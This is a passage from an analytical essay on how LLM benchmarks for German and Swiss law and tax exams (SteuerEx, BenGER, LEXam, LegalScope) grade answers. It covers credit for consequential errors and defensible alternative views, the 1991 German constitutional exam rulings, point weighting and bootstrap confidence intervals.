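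BenGER's prompt includes this principle, which German examiners call the *Folgefehlerprinzip*. The judge must assess later passages using the candidate's own intermediate result, as long as the method is sound. Wind and colleagues describe no such rule for SteuerEx, and their procedure makes one hard to apply. The judge grades each statement in a separate prompt that omits the points awarded for the others, so it cannot check whether it has already deducted points for the same mistake. Because it has the whole answer, it might still recognize a correct calculation from a wrong starting figure and give partial credit, but the rule that an incorrect statement earns zero discourages this.

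The effect grows with the length of a calculation. Take five steps with equal points, each of which uses the result of the step before, and a model that performs each step correctly 80 percent of the time. If the grader forgives consequential errors, the model earns 80 percent of the points on average. If the grader checks only the figures, the model earns the points for the third step only when the first three steps are all correct, which happens with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51 percent. For all five steps, the average is

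(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) / 5 ≈ 0.54

The model's skill at each step is the same in both cases, but it scores 80 percent in one and 54 percent in the other. How much this lowers scores on SteuerEx depends on how many of its statements build on earlier ones, which Wind and colleagues do not report.

The statements are called "independently scorable" because a grader can mark each one separately, but a model's success on one can still be related to its success on the next. An answer that starts from a different but defensible legal basis may lose the points for every statement that depends on the examiner's choice. Overlap can also work in a model's favor. If a reference solution mentions at the beginning and again at the end that a sale is taxable, and both statements carry points, one sentence in the answer can earn the points for both.

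Because the 752 statements are grouped into questions, they provide less evidence than 752 unrelated questions would. When Wind and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a model's score, they account for this by repeatedly resampling whole questions, with all their statements, rather than individual statements.

### Long answers

When a judge grades an answer against a list of statements, each additional paragraph is another chance to match one. A model that cannot determine whether the flat was a private or a business asset could discuss both possibilities. The judge would give credit for the sentence about a private sale, although an examiner would probably object that the candidate never chose. Wind and colleagues delete reasoning traces before grading, but a final answer can also include both possibilities.

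Their results suggest that vague coverage alone earns few points. Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model from 2024, was allowed the same answer length as almost all the other models but earned only 54 of the 1,035.5 points. However, small models often wrote fragments instead of long answers, so this score is weak evidence about vague coverage. A better test would add irrelevant or noncommittal paragraphs to existing answers and regrade them.

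BenGER offers more direct evidence on long answers. Nagl and colleagues used the judge's marks and each solution's length to search the models' solutions to the journal cases for five types of error. One type is the long but shallow answer, which has more than 2,000 words but earns at most half the points for applying the law and for depth on the main problems. The table shows how many of the 6,959 solutions from May 2026 were of each type.

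| Type of error | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Long but shallow | 992 | 14.3% |
| Argues from the wrong legal provisions | 541 | 7.8% |
| Correct outcome, weak application of the law | 18 | 0.3% |
| Wrong outcome, sound application of the law | 16 | 0.2% |
| Short, with little or no application of the law | 10 | 0.1% |

Long but shallow answers were most common among the flagship models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at 20 percent. The rate was 13.5 percent for models with downloadable weights and under 5 percent for the companies' smaller, cheaper models. Part of this difference arises because only answers over 2,000 words count as long, which excludes models that write briefly. Llama 4 averaged 709 words per case and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 699, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2,796. The lower rates therefore do not show that weaker models argue in more depth.

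Longer solutions do not necessarily score higher when the rubric has a separate mark for depth. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest solutions of the twelve models and averaged 51.5 points out of 100, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote little more than half as much and averaged 61.8. With statement-level scoring, the longer solutions might have gained points for each relevant rule they mentioned in passing. Nagl and colleagues did not grade the same answers that way, so the size of any such advantage is unknown.

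Other answers follow the expected four-step method and apply the law properly, but choose the wrong provisions. They made up 11 percent of the solutions from models with downloadable weights and 3.3 percent of those from the flagship models. On BenGER's dimensions, these answers get a good mark for method but poor marks for legal basis and knowledge. Grading against a list of statements would correctly give them few points, but would hardly distinguish them from incomplete answers. Only 119 solutions were long but shallow and also relied on the wrong provisions.

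The two rare mismatches between outcome and reasoning, which account for 34 of the 6,959 solutions, are harder to interpret. Nagl and colleagues take the small number as a sign that sound application and correct outcomes nearly always occur together. But the judge awards all ten marks in one response, so its mark for the outcome could influence its mark for the reasoning. On the short yes-or-no questions, the same judge rated the application as sound in one of every seven wrong answers, so it can separate the two at least when the decision is simple.

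### Wrong additions

An answer can also contain a false claim that has no counterpart in the reference solution. If the model in the invented example wrongly added that the seller owes value-added tax on the flat, the total would stay at three points, because none of the five statements mentions that tax. A judge that follows the formula cannot deduct points for the error elsewhere, because no statement can earn less than zero. The false claim lowers the score only if it contradicts one of the statements, even though it might cost a client who relied on the answer more money than any other sentence in it.

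The other designs allow deductions for wrong or irrelevant additions. BenGER's prompt lists invented requirements as a reason for a low mark in legal knowledge, and many irrelevant side topics as a reason for a low mark in identifying the issues. LEXam penalizes false citations, which are one common kind of wrong addition. A lecturer can deduct points for any wrong addition.

LegalScope has a separate dimension for the problem, but only in the half of the benchmark that uses court cases. There the judge gives separate marks from 0 to 4 for the relevance of the cited law, the validity of the argument, and constraint extraction, which means keeping to the assigned side, the given facts and the required format. Han and colleagues illustrate constraint extraction with a medical malpractice case in which the court had refused to order a new expert appraisal. The model had to defend that refusal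 using only the facts in the prompt.

Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model from 2025, wrote that the original experts had examined all the outpatient records and electrocardiograms and had followed a complete procedure. The prompt contained none of this. The answer received a 4 for its citations, a 3 for its argument and a 1 for constraint extraction, for an average of 2.67, or 67 on the 0-to-100 scale. With a 4 for constraint extraction, it would have scored 92. The invented facts made the argument sound more convincing, and a method that only checked for the right legal points would probably have missed them.

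### How strict a rubric should be

Even with fixed dimensions, someone has to decide how much an ordinary omission matters. Han and colleagues changed this decision twice while developing the rubric for court cases, and they report scores from all three rounds. This process did not include the exam half, which uses a single scale.

Their first rubric was a checklist that was easy to apply, but almost 80 percent of the marks were a 3 or a 4, the strongest models scored close to the maximum, and fluent answers did well even when they ignored important constraints. A stricter version removed this ceiling effect but sometimes penalized an ordinary omission almost as heavily as a failure to answer. The final version allows partial credit and limits it only for specific faults.

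| Version | Mean of all graded answers | Marks of 3 or 4 | Mean of the same 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial checklist | 77.3 | 79.8% | 76.8 |
| Strict version | 58.0 | 40.0% | 56.3 |
| Final version | 73.0 | 70.2% | 71.3 |

The means of 77.3, 58.0 and 73.0 come from different sets of answers, so the last column is the fairer comparison. The same 200 answers lost 20.5 points when the rubric became stricter and regained 15 when it was relaxed. A shift this large exceeds the gap between most of the models in the study, so percentages from different benchmarks cannot be compared, even if both benchmarks grade legal essays.

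The final rubric specifies how a serious fault lowers an answer's marks. An answer that cites no law gets a 0 for citation relevance, but it can still earn some credit for its argument. An answer that argues for the wrong side gets a 0 for constraint extraction and at most 2 for its argument. An answer with serious fabrication gets at most 1 for constraint extraction. These limits apply to single dimensions, so one fault no longer reduces the whole answer to zero.

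A lawyer who graded the same 200 answers gave them a mean of 75.5. The rejected checklist came closest, with a mean 1.3 points higher, while the final version's mean was 4.2 points lower. Matching a human average is evidently not enough to make a rubric good, because a judge can reach the same average by scoring weak answers too high and strong answers too low. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Han and colleagues used this lawyer's ratings in the calibration and held out only a second lawyer's.

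## Credit for sound reasoning that departs from the model solution

All of these rubrics start from a reference solution, so a grader has to decide how to score an answer that reasons differently. Two competent lawyers can apply the same statute to the same facts and disagree, so a law examiner has to judge the argument as well as the conclusion.

### How a German case solution works

Suppose a German law student is asked whether Anna committed criminal damage by letting the air out of Ben's bicycle tyres. The student answers in the four steps of the opinion style. The first step (*Obersatz*) is to name the provision to examine, by writing that Anna may have committed criminal damage under Section 303 of the Criminal Code. The student then explains its terms (*Definition*): a person damages a thing by impairing its substance or by making it more than slightly less useful. Next, the student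 applies this definition to the facts (*Subsumtion*), noting that the tyres are intact but Ben cannot ride until he has pumped them up. Finally, the student states the result (*Ergebnis*).

If Ben carries a pump, one student could argue that two minutes of pumping is only a slight inconvenience, and another that a bicycle nobody can ride is useless, however briefly. Both could earn nearly all the points despite reaching opposite results. A third student who wrote only "Anna is guilty" would earn very few, even if that matched the reference solution.

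German courts state the result first in their judgments, while the opinion style puts it last. According to Nagl and colleagues, students, state examination candidates and new lawyers all write in the opinion style.

Law schools in the United States often set issue-spotting exams. The student reads a long story with many possible claims and earns points for noticing them and arguing both sides. Predicting the outcome may count for little. A checklist suits such an exam fairly well, since missing one claim need not affect the points for the next. In a German case solution, however, an early decision determines which questions come up later.

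A model solution from Heidelberg University classifies a contractor's agreement to install windows in a building as a contract for work, because the main obligation was to fit the windows and the contractor had not made them. It adds that a student with good reasons could possibly apply sales law instead. That choice would affect the rest of the answer, in particular what the contractor must do to put a defect right.

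Students can also reach the examiner's result with weaker reasoning. In a criminal law case from Goethe University Frankfurt, students must decide whether a killing was treacherous, which would make it murder. Treachery requires a victim who suspects no attack. In the suggested solution, the killing is not treacherous, but according to its notes, students should not argue for this by claiming that the victim suspected an attack, because almost nothing in the facts supports that claim. In a good answer, the student would usually accept that the victim was unsuspecting and argue that the legal definition of treachery is too broad.

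### The decisions of 17 April 1991

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has limited how examiners may treat a candidate's differing opinion. On 17 April 1991 it issued two decisions on exams that control entry to a profession. BVerfGE 84, 34 concerns state exams in law in Lower Saxony and Hamburg, and the court lists BVerfGE 84, 59 as a case about a centralised multiple-choice exam for medical students.

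Until then, the administrative courts had mostly left it to examiners to decide what was right and wrong. The Leipzig law professor Rozek (2023) explains in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht* that the courts recognized no general principle against marking a correct answer wrong or a defensible view indefensible. They stepped in only when an examiner's misjudgment was so glaring that the result was plainly untenable.

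The constitutional judges found this too little protection for candidates whose careers depended on the result. An entry exam exists to keep out people who lack the necessary knowledge, and failing someone for a correct answer does not serve that purpose. From the constitutional right to choose an occupation, they derived a rule with two parts:

- If an answer is correct or a solution is usable, examiners may not in principle mark it wrong and fail the candidate for it.
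- If the question leaves room for different views, the examiner has some freedom in assessing the answer, but the candidate has some freedom in giving it. Examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has supported it consistently with weighty arguments.

Rozek cites both decisions for the second part. He also takes from the medical case that a well-founded position on a disputed question must not harm a candidate's career just because the examiners disagree with it. Courts must be able to check whether an answer was defensible, with experts' help if necessary. The rule is still in use, and a ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2020), the Bavarian state's legal database, repeats it.

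Under this rule, a defensible answer is not entitled to full points. Examiners still decide how difficult the task was, how convincing the arguments are, how well the candidate organized them, and how much a gap or mistake should count. Rozek adds that these judgments must be comprehensible and free of contradictions. If an examiner has mixed such judgments with one about the law itself, a court must separate the two. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Prüfungsrecht* (2018) summarizes a Federal Administrative Court case on a state law exam in which this distinction came up again.

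Both candidates in the law case lost, which shows how narrow the protection is. The Federal Constitutional Court's *關於「法院審核職業有關之考試」之判決* (1991), a Chinese translation of the decision, describes their complaints. The candidate from Lower Saxony had passed but wanted better grades. He had received six points for presenting a case file and believed the examiners had rejected his legal view, a minority opinion with support in the literature. The judges replied that the examiners had not considered the whole presentation wrong, since they gave it six points, a "satisfactory" grade. They added that a candidate can explain or apply a minority opinion badly.

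The Hamburg candidate had failed the first state examination for the second time. The graders had criticized his discussion of how to unwind a failed exchange, although he said he had followed the prevailing opinion. They later softened this criticism but kept the grade, because much of the paper was superficial, unclear or poorly reasoned. The judges therefore saw no sign that the original criticism had affected the result. If it might have, a court could have annulled the exam decision and sent the paper back to the examiners, but it could not have set a new grade.

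The decisions bind German examining bodies, but not the University of Zurich, whose exams make up LEXam, or researchers who grade a language model. They still matter for benchmarks because Wind and colleagues write that SteuerEx's scoring "closely mirrors real examination practice", and a grader that marks a defensible answer wrong departs from that practice.

### Three answers to one tax question

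An answer can differ from the reference solution because it is incomplete, takes another defensible view, or contains a mistake that affects later results. Graders need to treat these cases differently, as a simplified, invented example shows.

An engineer flies to a trade fair and adds a holiday. Of the ten days, she spends two travelling, four at the fair and four on the beach. The flights cost 1,200 euros and the fair ticket 300. How much can she deduct from her taxable income as work expenses? Assume that tax law lets her split the cost of the flights between work and holiday by time, but tax lawyers disagree about how to count the travel days.

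The reference solution leaves out the travel days because they served both work and private purposes. Four of the remaining eight days were for work, so the taxpayer can deduct half of the 1,200 euro cost of the flights, or 600 euros. With 300 euros for the ticket, the total deduction is 900 euros.

Three candidates answer as follows:

- **Incomplete:** The first also leaves out the travel days and arrives at 600 euros for the flights, but stops there and forgets the ticket.
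- **Defensible:** The second argues that a taxpayer must prove that an expense was for work, and that the engineer can prove this for only four of the ten days. This gives 40 percent of the flights, or 480 euros, and a total of 780 euros.
- **Mistaken:** The third writes that the travel days should be left out, but then divides four by ten anyway. This also gives 480 euros for the flights and 780 euros in total.

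In the table, the examiner finds the second candidate's argument convincing and does not penalize the same mistake twice, while the strict judge gives points only for what matches the reference solution.

| Statement in the reference solution | Maximum | Incomplete, both graders | Defensible, examiner | Defensible, strict judge | Mistaken, examiner | Mistaken, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
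| The cost of the flights can be divided | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Without the travel days, half the trip was for work | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 600 euros of the flights are deductible | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The ticket is fully deductible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The total is 900 euros | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **10** | **3** | **8** | **4** |

The graders agree on the incomplete answer, because everything in it matches the reference solution. They disagree sharply on the other two, and the strict judge reverses the examiner's ranking of the three candidates. It gives the third candidate's mistaken answer one point more than the defensible one, because that candidate stated the examiner's rule before breaking it. These two answers end with the same figures, so a grader can distinguish them only by their reasoning.

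The 1991 rule protects only the second candidate. Examiners decide how many points to deduct for a gap or a mistake, so the third candidate cannot use the rule to demand points for correct calculations from a wrong starting figure. Many examiners give these points anyway, because the later steps show a skill that the first mistake did not affect.

### How the benchmarks treat a different view

SteuerEx's design is closest to the strict judge, although its judge checks for the same legal meaning rather than the same words. A good judge would accept either "half the trip was for work" or "four of the eight relevant days were at the fair", because they express the same point. But "40 percent" does not mean the same as "half", however good the argument for it, so an instruction to accept equivalent statements does not cover a defensible answer with a different conclusion.

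The judge sees the whole answer each time, so it might recognize a good argument for another view and give partial credit. But it would have to do this again for each statement that depends on that view.

Suppose 20 percent of an exam's points depend on disputed choices. A language model that defensibly departs from the model solution on half of those points, and gets no credit for them, loses 10 of every 100 points. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and SteuerLLM, which Wind and colleagues presented in 2026, were 11 percentage points apart on SteuerEx. Their order would stay the same if both lost 10 points, but their losses could differ. Wind and colleagues generated SteuerLLM's training data from real exam material, so the model may have learned the views that examiners prefer.

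LEXam's grading prompt follows the professor even more explicitly. According to *LEXAM*, the team tuned it to the structure of the professor's solution instead of a general theory of legal reasoning. The effect on a student's score depends on how the answer departs from that solution. The two students who disagreed about the bicycle tyres used the same structure, so either could lose points only for the result. A student who applied sales law to the Heidelberg windows would have to discuss different provisions, and a judge looking for the professor's structure could mark down most of the answer.

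Taking the lowest of three judges' scores may make it harder for a defensible departure from the model solution to get full credit, because one judge that fails to recognize it is enough to lower the score. If each judge recognizes such a departure 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three recognize it only 51 percent of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In practice the judges probably miss some of the same answers, which would make the effect smaller. *LEXAM* found that taking the lowest score improved grading overall, but it could still lead to harsher marks for unusual answers.

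BenGER grades answers on ten dimensions, which limits how many points an answer can lose for departing from the model solution. The correctness of the result is worth 20 of the 100 points, so an answer that lost all 20 but earned full marks elsewhere would still get 80. If the judge also rejected its legal basis, it would get 70, well above the pass mark of 50. The judge might lower other marks too, for example because the answer skips issues that come up only under the examiner's approach.

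This could affect one of BenGER's findings. Nagl and colleagues used the judge's marks to identify the 541 solutions that argue from the wrong provisions, and the judge had one reference solution for each case. Some of these answers may have used a different provision that a human examiner would have accepted, but we can't tell how many from the marks alone.

Whoever wrote a case for the benchmark also graded the solutions to it. Nagl and colleagues left these grades out when they measured how well the human graders agreed, because the case writer had privileged knowledge of the intended solution. They could not take this precaution with the LLM judge, which always receives the intended solution.

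### Rubrics that allow alternatives

The simplest remedy is to note another acceptable view in the reference solution, as in the Heidelberg example. Human examiners can work with such a note because they can transfer the remaining points to the candidate's reasoning. A judge that grades one fixed statement at a time needs more precise instructions on what should replace the statements that no longer apply.

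For calculations, the rubric can replace fixed amounts with formulas. In the trade fair example, let *s* be the share of the flights that the candidate treats as work-related. The last two amounts are then

Deductible flights = 1,200 × s

Total deduction = 1,200 × s + 300

With s = 0.5 the total is 900 euros, and with s = 0.4 it is 780 euros. The grader decides once whether the candidate has justified the share, then checks the later figures against that candidate's own share. If the grader accepts the second candidate's argument, the three answers receive the same marks the examiner gave, which were seven, ten and eight points. After the disputed step, the grader treats defensible views and consequential errors the same way, and so has to tell them apart only once.

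When another view raises different legal questions, formulas are not enough, and the rubric needs a branch for each acceptable route. Each branch has its own list of statements and the same maximum score. In the Heidelberg case, one branch would cover contracts for work and the other sales law.

The grader must choose the branch that matches the candidate's reasoning, not the one that gives the higher score. Suppose the trade fair question had a second list for the view that all ten days count, with 40 percent, 480 euros and 780 euros as the correct figures. A judge that tried both lists, compared only the figures and kept the higher score would give the third candidate ten points, even though that candidate's answer contradicts itself.

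The number of complete solutions also doubles with each independent disputed point that has two defensible answers, so an exam with five such points has 32 (2⁵). The examiner does not have to write all of them, because a choice often affects only a few later statements. But somebody with legal knowledge must still identify the disputed points in advance, and a good candidate may think of an argument that the examiner did not.

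German exam law deals with unexpected arguments after grading, by giving candidates a right to learn the main reasons for a grade and to raise objections that the examiners must consider. A benchmark could imitate this by having a lawyer review answers that lost most of the later points because the judge rejected an early step. The judge in SteuerEx already gives a one-sentence reason for every mark, which is part of what such a review requires.

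Another approach is to accept that experts will disagree. Nagl and colleagues treat the grade for a legal answer as a range of plausible expert judgments, and they had three people grade each of 45 solutions without knowing its source. If two of the three accept an unusual argument, it keeps most of its credit when the grades are averaged. With a single grader, it might get full credit or none.

They also compared the LLM judge's grades with these human grades and found a correlation of 0.76. This supports the judge's grading in general, but it is weak evidence that the judge grades defensible departures fairly, because harsh grades on a few such answers would barely change the correlation across the whole sample. A more direct test would use pairs of answers that experts consider equally good, one following the reference solution and the other defending a different view. The average difference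 between the judge's scores within each pair would show how many points a model loses for disagreeing with the examiner.

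## How point weights shape the total score

Wind and colleagues add up the points for all 115 SteuerEx questions, so a 60-point question counts thirty times as much as a two-point one. Combining 18 exams this way has unintended side effects. The examiners' points seem a natural choice of weights, but they were set for one exam and one group of students at a time.

### What an examiner's points express

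An examiner may give a step many points because it is central to the case, takes a long time to write out, or is too hard for most students, and a reader cannot tell from the points alone which reason applied. Wind and colleagues say that a statement's points reflect its relevance under the original scheme, and that more complex questions carry more weight.

Points that partly reflect a task's length do little harm in an exam for students. Students use the points to plan their time, and a long task should count for more because it takes more of that time. Length matters less for a language model. Suppose a question asks for ten years of depreciation, with one point for each year. A student has to work for all ten points, but a model that can calculate the first year can probably calculate the other nine, so the ten points count nearly the same piece of knowledge ten times.

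Points also depend on how the examiner divided the exam. Each exam contributes between 46 and 71 points to SteuerEx, however many questions it has. The fundamentals exam of winter 2019/20 has 15 questions worth 58 points, or just under four each. The income tax exam from the same semester is a single case worth 63 points. That case counts about sixteen times as much as an average fundamentals question because it fills a whole exam, not because it is sixteen times as important.

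Adding up the points therefore comes close to giving each of the 18 exams the same weight. An advantage is that the total stays the same if a benchmark builder splits a long case into parts. The drawback is that each subject's weight depends on how many of its exams the builders obtained. Corporate tax counts about four times as much as the taxation of partnerships because the collection has five exams on corporate tax and one on partnerships.

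### Nominal weight and real influence

A question's nominal weight is its share of the available points, but its influence on a ranking also depends on how much the models' scores on it differ. Suppose question A is worth 60 points and question B is worth 20. Three models earn 12, 11 and 10 points on A, and 4, 12 and 20 on B. Their totals are 16, 23 and 30, so the ranking is the reverse of their order on A, even though A carries three quarters of the points.

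Statisticians can express this influence as a share of the variation in the totals. If X is the number of points each model earns on a question, and T is each model's total, then

Influence = Cov(X, T) / Var(T)

The variance, Var, measures how widely the totals spread. The covariance, Cov, measures how much the question's points rise and fall with the totals. Each question has a share of the influence, and the shares add up to 100 percent. In the example, B's share is 114 percent and A's is −14 percent, because A slightly narrows the gaps that B creates.

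The same formula works for whole categories. The last column of this table shows the formula applied to the category results that Wind and colleagues published for their 17 models.

| Category | Questions | Points | Share of points | Share of variation in totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of tax law | 56 | 269 | 26% | 40% |
| Corporate tax | 44 | 261.5 | 25% | 26% |
| Income tax | 4 | 189 | 18% | 15% |
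| Fiscal code | 3 | 129 | 12% | 7% |
| Value-added tax | 4 | 121 | 12% | 8% |
| Partnerships | 4 | 66 | 6% | 4% |

The fundamentals exams influence the ranking much more than their points suggest, because the models' scores on them range from 8 to 62 percent. Questions on the fiscal code, which governs tax procedure, do little to separate the models because every model scored between 0 and 20 percent on them, even if an examiner might consider the subject essential.

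These shares depend on which models are compared. A group of stronger models might differ most on the fiscal code and hardly at all on the fundamentals. The shares also vary between pairs of models. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and SteuerLLM, from 2026, both scored 38 percent in corporate tax, so that subject contributed nothing to the gap between them, although it carries a quarter of the benchmark's points. More than half of the gap came from the fundamentals.

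BenGER's rubric has a similar mismatch, since its ten points for form barely separate the models. When Nagl and colleagues left these points out, the ranking of the twelve models stayed the same on both the 15 cases written for the benchmark and the journal cases.

### How many questions carry the total

Four of the six SteuerEx categories contain only 15 of the 115 questions, but these 15 carry 505 of the 1,035.5 points, or 49 percent. Three of the 15 questions are cases that each make up a whole exam. They are worth 63, 66 and 67 points, while the smallest question in the benchmark is worth one. Together, the three cases account for 19 percent of all points.

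The effective number of questions summarizes this concentration. It is the number of equally weighted questions that would spread the weight as widely as the actual ones do. If M₁ to M₁₁₅ are the maximum points of the questions, then

Effective number = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M₁₁₅)² / (M₁² + M₂² + … + M₁₁₅²)

The effective number of questions on an exam is the square of the total points divided by the sum of the squared points for each question. Three questions worth 20 points each give 60² / (3 × 20²) = 3. If they are worth 10, 10 and 40 points, the effective number is 3,600 / 1,800 = 2, because the largest question carries two-thirds of the points.

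The paper on SteuerEx does not list the points of every question, but the category averages are enough for an upper limit. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when all questions in a category are worth the same. Using the average points in each category, in the order of the table, the sum of squares is at least

56 × 4.80² + 44 × 5.94² + 4 × 47.25² + 3 × 43² + 4 × 30.25² + 4 × 16.5² ≈ 22,070

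The square of 1,035.5 is about 1,072,260. Dividing this by 22,070 gives 48.6, so SteuerEx is equivalent to at most about 49 equally weighted questions. Using the points for each exam, which Wind and colleagues list in their supplement, lowers this limit to about 44.

If every question were equally informative, a score based on 44 questions would have a margin of error about 1.6 times as wide as one based on 115. The actual loss of precision is probably smaller, because the three fiscal code questions contain 76 scorable statements, and a percentage averaged over about 25 statements varies less than one averaged over two. But statements within a case are related, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 separate questions would.

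### A ranking that depends on the weights

Google's Gemma-3-27B (2025) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) are close enough for the weights to decide which one leads. These are their percentages in the category table:

| Category | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of tax law | 38 | 41 |
| Corporate tax | 14 | 22 |
| Income tax | 22 | 23 |
| Fiscal code | 9 | 11 |
| Value-added tax | 37 | 26 |
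| Partnerships | 24 | 12 |

GPT-4o-mini leads in four categories, and Gemma leads by a wide margin in the other two, value-added tax and partnerships. Those two categories, which contain eight questions in total, make up a third of the score if all six categories count equally, 18 percent if categories are weighted by points, and 7 percent if they are weighted by number of questions.

| Weight of each category | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-4o-mini |
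|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.0 | 22.5 |
| By points | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| By number of questions | 27.0 | 30.8 |

The first row is the plain average of the six percentages. For the last row, each percentage counts as often as its category has questions. Gemma's result, for example, is

(56 × 38 + 44 × 14 + 4 × 22 + 3 × 9 + 4 × 37 + 4 × 24) / 115 ≈ 27.0

The answers and marks are the same in every row, but Gemma leads by 1.5 percentage points in the first row and GPT-4o-mini leads by almost four in the last. Someone who wants a model with knowledge of every field of tax law might prefer the first row, while someone who expects mostly questions like those in the larger categories might prefer the last. Gemma's lead in the first row is weak evidence about either model, though, because its advantage comes from only eight questions. Wind and colleagues ran significance tests only between SteuerLLM and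 each of the other models, so they report none for this pair.

### Why the published totals differ from the points earned

In the main results table, Gemma leads GPT-4o-mini by 236 points to 226. This contradicts the point-weighted calculation, and SteuerLLM's total does not add up either.

The main table gives SteuerLLM 294 points, or 28 percent. Two other tables break down its results by category but list different maximum points. One has 234.5 points for corporate tax and 296 for the fundamentals, while the other has 261.5 and 269. The maximum points add up to 1,035.5 in both tables, and the supplement's list of exams supports the second. Multiplying SteuerLLM's percentages by the maximum points gives a total of about 328 in the first table and 341 in the second, neither of which is close to the 294 in the main table.

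A table in the supplement explains most of this. SteuerLLM's observed score, the points it earned divided by the points available, was 32.93 percent, or 341 points. The 294 points are an average over simulated versions of the benchmark, as are the 399 points (39 percent) that the main table gives for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 actually earned about 458 points, or 44.2 percent.

| Model | Observed score | Average of simulations | Difference |
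|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 44.2% | 38.5% | −5.7 |
| SteuerLLM (2026) | 32.9% | 28.4% | −4.6 |
| Open-SteuerLLM (2026) | 29.9% | 23.2% | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 26.9% | 21.8% | −5.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B (2025) | 26.4% | 22.8% | −3.6 |

The simulations also change the models' ranking, because the differences vary from model to model. GPT-4o-mini was half a point ahead of Gemma on the points it earned, but a point behind in the main table. Four other pairs of neighboring models among the 17 also swap places.

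### The points-constrained bootstrap

The simulations are a form of bootstrap, a common method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular questions in a test. In an ordinary bootstrap of SteuerEx, a program would draw 115 questions at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some questions would appear two or three times and others not at all. The program would calculate the model's score on this new set, then repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the scores form the confidence interval.

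In SteuerEx, the number of available points in each such set would vary with how many large cases it included. Wind and colleagues wanted to keep the total at 1,035.5, so their program draws questions until the points add up to exactly that number, choosing only from those that still fit. If 20 points remain, it cannot draw a 66-point case. A simpler solution would have been to let the total vary and divide the earned points by the available points in each set.

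The constraint favors small questions, because only they fit near the end. Wind and colleagues acknowledge this bias and attribute the gap between the simulated and observed scores to it, but it seems too small to explain the gap. While at least 67 points remain, every question fits and is equally likely to be drawn, so these draws should reproduce the observed percentage on average. The choice is restricted for at most the last 67 points, about 6.5 percent of the total. Even if SteuerLLM had earned nothing on those points, its average would have fallen from 32.9 to about 30.8 percent, still above the simulated 28.4.

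Drawing small questions too often should have raised SteuerLLM's score, unless it did especially badly on the smallest ones. Most small questions belong to corporate tax and the fundamentals, its two best categories, where it earned 36 and 49 percent of the points. Something else in the calculation probably lowered the averages, but what that was is not clear from the published description.

The confidence intervals shifted with the averages. They run from 18 to 29 percent for Open-SteuerLLM and from 18 to 26 percent for GPT-4o-mini, so neither includes the model's actual score. Wind and colleagues advise treating the intervals as descriptive and using a separate test to compare models.

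That test, a permutation test, uses the observed points. For each question, it takes the difference between two models' points and flips its sign at random, as if the models had swapped answers. The researchers repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the random flips produce an overall gap at least as large as the real one. The gap of six percentage points between SteuerLLM and GPT-4o-mini was very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0029). The gap between SteuerLLM and Open-SteuerLLM could more easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.19). Their observed scores are only three percentage points apart, although the main table shows a gap of five.

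### Narrow intervals from three questions

The fiscal code category contains only three questions, yet the published intervals for all 17 models have zero width. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 20 percent with a standard deviation of 0.

The fixed total is the likely reason. One of the questions is worth 67 points and the other two are worth 62 together. If those two were worth, say, 30 and 32 points, a simulated exam could reach exactly 129 only by drawing each of the three questions once. Every simulated exam would then be identical to the original, and the score would never change. Wind and colleagues warn that their intervals can be "narrow or degenerate" in such categories even though the real uncertainty is large.

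An ordinary bootstrap would not solve the problem, because its interval can never extend beyond the best and worst results in the sample. Suppose a model scores 5, 20 and 35 percent on three questions of equal weight. The chance of drawing the worst question three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7 percent, and the chance is the same for the best question. Both are more than 2.5 percent, so the 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 35 percent.

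Of all the fiscal code questions the examiner might have set, the model would score above its median on half and below it on the other half. Three randomly chosen questions all fall on the same side of the median with a probability of 2 × 0.5³, or 25 percent, so the nominal 95 percent interval would contain the median only 75 percent of the time. With four questions, as in three of the other categories, the range from the worst to the best result contains the median 87.5 percent of the time, and the bootstrap interval is usually narrower than that range. The only real remedy for this low coverage is to collect more exams.

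### Other ways to combine the marks

The total score could weight every question equally, with each contributing its percentage regardless of its points. *LEXAM* reports the average judge score over the open questions and mentions no exam points. BenGER also gives every case the same weight, because each is marked out of 100. Averaging over thousands of questions makes the margin of error small. GPT-5, from 2025, averaged 70.2 on the open questions in *LEXAM*, with a standard error of 0.4.

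Equal weights would suit SteuerEx less well than point weights. Fundamentals and corporate tax would make up 87 percent of the score, and the result would depend on how the benchmark's builders had split the exams into questions. The corporate tax exam with 14 questions would count fourteen times as much as an income tax case that fills a whole exam, even though the corporate tax exam is worth fewer points. Grading errors on small questions would also have a larger effect. If a grader gave half a point too little on a one-point question, the total score would fall by as much as if the model had lost 33 points on a 66-point case.

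Averaging the category scores with equal weight keeps large categories from dominating the total score. This suits a score meant to describe knowledge across all of tax law. In SteuerEx, however, each fiscal code question would on average account for 5.6 percent of the total, and each fundamentals question for 0.3 percent. The effective number of questions would fall to at most 32. Category averages are more useful reported separately than combined into one number, as long as the number of questions in each category is also given.

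**Item response models.** Testing organizations often use statistical models that estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. The psychologist Fumiko Samejima published a version for partial credit, the graded response model, in 1969. It uses the formula

P(at least level k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

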